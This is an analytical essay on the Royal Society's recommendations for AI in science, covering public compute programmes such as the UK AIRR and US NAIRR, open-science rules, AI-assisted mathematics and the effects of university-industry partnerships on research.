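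Outsiders could check the results much more easily than they could have produced them. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and checking a Lean proof doesn't require the model that found it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The working group's worry about reliability hardly applies here, but the question of who gets to make discoveries and which problems they choose remains.

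The choice of problems has already caused a dispute. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding. The Royal Society's working group feared that companies would write the tests and academics would follow, but in mathematics companies have made tests out of problems academics already cared about. Giving more people access to the best models would only partly address the medallists' concern, because famous problems might then be solved even faster.

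Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Most of the mathematicians presumably used models that anyone can pay for. Access is most unequal for the hardest problems, where a few months' head start can decide who solves them first. A government can't remove that advantage by buying GPUs for universities unless companies also let outsiders use their unreleased models.

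## The recommendations and what governments and companies have done since

The working group's first recommendation is for governments, research funders and AI developers to improve access to AI infrastructure. The Royal Society suggests three ways to do this. Organisations with powerful computers and useful data would share them with other researchers. Governments, companies and universities would open up good datasets, including sensitive ones that researchers could analyse in secure environments. Funders would support efforts to track and reduce the environmental impact of the extra computing.

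The report sets no budget or capacity target for any of these actions and names no body responsible for them, partly because the working group left the provision of high-performance computing out of its study.

In its third recommendation, on open science, the working group makes the tougher suggestion that policymakers consider ways to deter closed ecosystems, for example by making companies release the training data, benchmarks and methods behind the research they lead. This could improve reliability more than sharing computers would.

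But a company could avoid such a rule by publishing less research. Some training data also contain patient records or copyrighted text that the company has no right to release. The working group calls for "responsible" release, which leaves the difficult decision about what to release to whoever drafts the law. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary may help novelists work out whether a company used their books, but researchers could not use it to repeat a study.

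### A CERN for AI

The Royal Society's press release presents investment in "CERN-style" infrastructure as one of the recommendations. But the report itself mentions regional hubs "akin to a CERN for AI" as one existing proposal for improving access, citing an interim report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

Regional hubs would differ considerably from CERN, which is a single laboratory. CERN's main particle collider has run since 2008, while AI chips are out of date in about five years. A public AI laboratory would also compete with some of the world's richest companies for chips and engineers, whereas physicists don't have to outbid companies for colliders.

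Europe's nearest equivalent is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the European Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, less than a tenth of what CERN spends each year. It is a virtual institute, meaning that it pools computing power, data and researchers from existing institutions.

The European Union also has a network of AI Factories, publicly funded centres that offer computing power and advice. EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, runs a British branch funded by the European Commission and the UK government. EPCC's *Pilot-UK AI Factory Antenna* describes a service for industry and the public sector, mainly in manufacturing, engineering and health. When the network's members met in Dublin in September 2026, they talked mostly about helping organisations adopt AI, according to EPCC's *UK AI Factory Antenna represented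 at EuroHPC User Days 2026* (2026). That is a reasonable aim, but it won't do much for university researchers in fields such as ecology.

### Britain's public machines

The UK's main programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), began before the report. The government chose Bristol as the site of the AIRR's largest machine, Isambard-AI, in September 2023. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A second machine, Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs, and Cambridge has since added a third, Zenith. The government has promised to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion.

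Edinburgh has waited longer for its supercomputer. In October 2023, the Conservative government promised the city one that could do a billion billion calculations a second. The new Labour government shelved the £800 million project in August 2024, along with £500 million for the AIRR, and said that its predecessor had never set the money aside. In June 2025 it changed course and promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) recounts the two parties' long argument over whether the original funding existed. EPCC (2026) was still choosing a supplier in autumn 2026 and expects the service to start in early 2028.

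Researchers apply for AIRR time in GPU-hours. The table converts each award into the number of GPUs that would use it up by running nonstop for the whole period. It draws on Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and, for the last row, the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025).

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers at any UK organisation | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 5 |
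| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's priority areas | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |
| System takeover | Projects serving a government "mission" | Up to 1,400,000 | 2 weeks | Up to about 4,200 |

Academic AI researchers typically have about four GPUs, so a Gateway award roughly doubles their computing power for three months. The award is useful for testing an idea, and one Oxford team spent its 10,000 hours on cancer vaccine research. But an award provides about a twentieth of what a team would need to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 7 trillion fragments of text. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* says that Gateway awards come with no funding, so applicants must already have someone to do the work.

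A system takeover would provide enough computing power to train that 7-billion-parameter model almost seven times. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion fragments would take about three times as long as a takeover lasts.

On a route that closed in January 2026, UKRI expected applicants for larger awards to have used a small award first. Those who hadn't would spend their first month proving that their plans worked. This trial month stops people from wasting many GPU-hours on broken code, although it probably favours groups that already have a good software engineer. UKRI also tried distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals.

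### Who gets the time

AI Open Access is limited to materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and research on AI-driven discovery. A climate scientist or historian whose work falls outside these fields can get a Gateway award, but not the larger AI Open Access award. The Royal Society's press release called for infrastructure that would serve all scientific disciplines.

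The government's reason for being selective is that Britain can't lead in every field. But a study it commissioned from Technopolis points the other way. According to Salmon, Technopolis found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years, and concluded that future demand would probably be spread across many disciplines. (The count came from publications, so it shows interest in AI better than it shows a need for GPUs. The arts and humanities presumably also started from a low base.)

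London Economics evaluated the AIRR's first phase for the government and counted 414 projects at 43 universities, about a quarter of those in the country. That seems good for such a new service, but the count doesn't show how much of the computing time went beyond the best-equipped universities, because one large award can use as much time as a hundred Gateway projects.

London Economics also found that capacity had been sufficient to meet demand during the period it studied, which suggests that British researchers were less short of GPUs than some people think. One explanation is that many people who could have used the machines didn't apply, because they lacked the skills or had never heard of the scheme. The evaluators add that demand has begun to reach the system's limits, as the government also gives computing time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund. Most users surveyed said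 that the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, though people whose applications failed might have answered differently.

Technopolis's forecast of demand is hard to believe. Salmon reports an estimate of 33–40 billion H100 hours a year today, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion hours would keep 3.8 million H100s running continuously all year. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute, and 15% of 33 billion hours would take more than 500,000 chips. Isambard-AI and Dawn have fewer than 6,500 between them, and Britain's other national machines are far too small to make up the difference. The 15% may be a share of survey answers, or one of the figures may be in the wrong units. The government shouldn't plan around the 1.1 trillion figure until somebody explains the estimate of current demand.

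National capacity has grown, but access to one regional system has narrowed. Eight universities in northern England shared Bede, a GPU system that also set aside time for external users. Its funding ended in July 2026, and six of the eight are paying to keep it running for another year. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) explains that external users no longer get an allocation. Manchester's share rises from an eighth to a sixth. Demand for Bede's newest Nvidia chips exceeds supply, while its V100s, a type that Nvidia launched in 2017, have spare capacity.

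Under the AI for Science Strategy, which has up to £137 million, the government will explore a network that uses spare time on university computers to generate scientific datasets by simulation.

The strategy has much in common with the Royal Society's advice on data. The government plans a data store next to Isambard-AI, and by 2030 it wants publicly owned research facilities to keep all useful experimental data in reusable form. It will also seek agreements that let researchers see companies' failed experiments, which pharmaceutical firms rarely publish. It is following the example of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held 172,816 experimentally determined structures by 2020 and supplied AlphaFold's training data. The government argues that materials science and neuroscience lack an equivalent of AlphaFold because they have no such archive. That explanation may be too simple,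 but it supports the working group's view that chips alone won't be enough.

The strategy is vague about environmental impact. It promises "appropriate steps" and describes plans to warm Edinburgh homes with waste heat, but it doesn't specify what will be measured.

### The American pilot

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot began in January 2024, also before the report. It gives researchers and teachers time on government computers and services donated by companies. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. An official task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years. The $35 million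 pays for people to run the resource, and Congress would still have to fund most of the computers.

The pilot has a presence in all 50 states, but its use may still be uneven. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate the pilot, so they can't show whether its use is more evenly spread. The same universities carry out most of America's academic research, so 71% may be close to their share of the people who need a supercomputer.

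Lack of staff time is a better argument that small universities lose out. Allen and Taufer point out that researchers at less wealthy institutions often write proposals, plan budgets and handle compliance themselves. Their example is a $293 million Department of Energy call for AI research, with a first deadline about six weeks after it opened. A university with a grants office and existing partners can respond in that time, but a lecturer teaching four courses probably can't. Free GPU-hours don't solve the shortage of staff time, and a long application form makes it worse.

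### The gap with industry and the suppliers

The UK has promised to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, over about five years. If the training compute of notable models keeps doubling every five months, it will grow twentyfold in 22 months. In that case, even if the UK finishes on time, its public machines will be much further behind those of the largest companies in 2030 than they are now.

Salmon notes that in one year Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the public world supercomputer rankings, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Their true positions are probably lower, because many AI companies don't submit their machines.

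The AIRR can still be worth the money. Gábor Csányi's team at Cambridge is using Isambard-AI to develop MACE, a leading AI model of materials, and doesn't need computers to match OpenAI's. UKRI has also put £60 million into two new laboratories, led by University College London and Oxford. According to WebWire's *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race*, one will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without huge central computers. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, interprets this as recognition that Britain can't beat the large technology companies with money and compute. If either laboratory succeeds, academics everywhere would need fewer GPUs, but companies could use the same methods, so the gap might not narrow.

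Public computers also come from private suppliers. The American firm HPE supplied Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* lists AMD, Dell and Intel as the partners behind the university's two machines. The AIRR therefore uses chips from three designers, which gives the government some protection if one of them raises prices or changes its products.

The protection is weaker further down the supply chain. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips, and it also made the main computing parts of Dawn's Intel GPUs, so a problem at TSMC would affect all three suppliers. Public ownership of a supercomputer still matters because the owner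 decides who uses it and no company can withdraw it halfway through a study, but it doesn't make the country independent of these companies.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treated concentration as a risk in its January 2025 edition. It warned of a divide between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the rest, and that if many organisations rely on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all at once. In science, laboratories that share a model may make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other's results. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, and its discussion of society-wide risks focuses on jobs and human autonomy.

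### Partnerships and independence

Chapter four of the Royal Society's report recommends closer ties with companies as well as warning about them. The working group favours sabbaticals, shared projects and joint posts, in which someone works for a university and a company at once. The chapter also discusses university policies on intellectual property, which settle who owns an invention from a partnership.

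One interviewee called a joint role "completely liberating". A professor who works for both a university and a company can use the company's computers, data and engineers without giving up teaching. The university keeps someone it might otherwise have lost, and doctoral students keep their supervisor. But the professor may also have to judge a product the company sells, or ask the company for permission to publish.

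The chemistry dataset Open Molecules 2025 is the best recent example of what partnership can do. Meta and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used idle time on their computers to run more than 100 million calculations, covering 83 million molecular systems. They published the results, though no mandate required Meta to do so, and academics used them to train versions of MACE on Isambard-AI, a public machine. But Meta doesn't sell chemicals, and a drug company might be less willing to share data on its own molecules.

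Some partnerships are more commercial, such as the Materials Innovation Factory, an £81 million robotic laboratory that the University of Liverpool founded with the consumer goods company Unilever. The UK government praises it for more than 200 patents and over £400 million in annual sales growth, but these figures don't measure how much of the work other scientists can use.

Companies have also made broader agreements with governments and universities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK government that promised British scientists priority access to some of its scientific AI tools, and it planned to open an automated materials laboratory in the UK. More public GPUs couldn't provide that early access. But a memorandum of this kind isn't a binding contract, so scientists who plan a five-year project around it are taking a risk. In March 2025,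 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models for a consortium of 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. Such support helps researchers, but it also gets them used to one company's products.

OpenAI now runs a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on the plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists who were exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, so a company's product may influence the choice of research topics without any contract or joint post. All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor, and outsiders would need the company's data to check the findings.

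In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that AI research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic research. The research involving companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and paid less attention to health applications and the social effects of AI. This fits the working group's worry, but it doesn't prove that working with companies changes what academics study. Companies may have chosen academic partners who already worked on the topics the companies cared about.

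Older evidence comes from the life sciences, where company funding has a longer history. Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 academics at 50 American universities for *Participation of Life-Science Faculty in Research Relationships with Industry* (1996). Of those with industry funding, 35% had considered commercial factors when choosing topics, compared with 14% of those without. Academics with industry funding were also about three times as likely to say their research had produced trade secrets.

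The same survey supports partnership with companies up to a point. Academics with industry funding were at least as productive as their colleagues, except for those who got more than two-thirds of their research money from companies. Those academics published less than academics who got a smaller share from companies. The survey can't show what caused the difference, and biology in the 1990s was not much like AI today. If the pattern holds for AI, a university could keep most of the benefits of working with companies by limiting the share of any one group's budget that comes from them.
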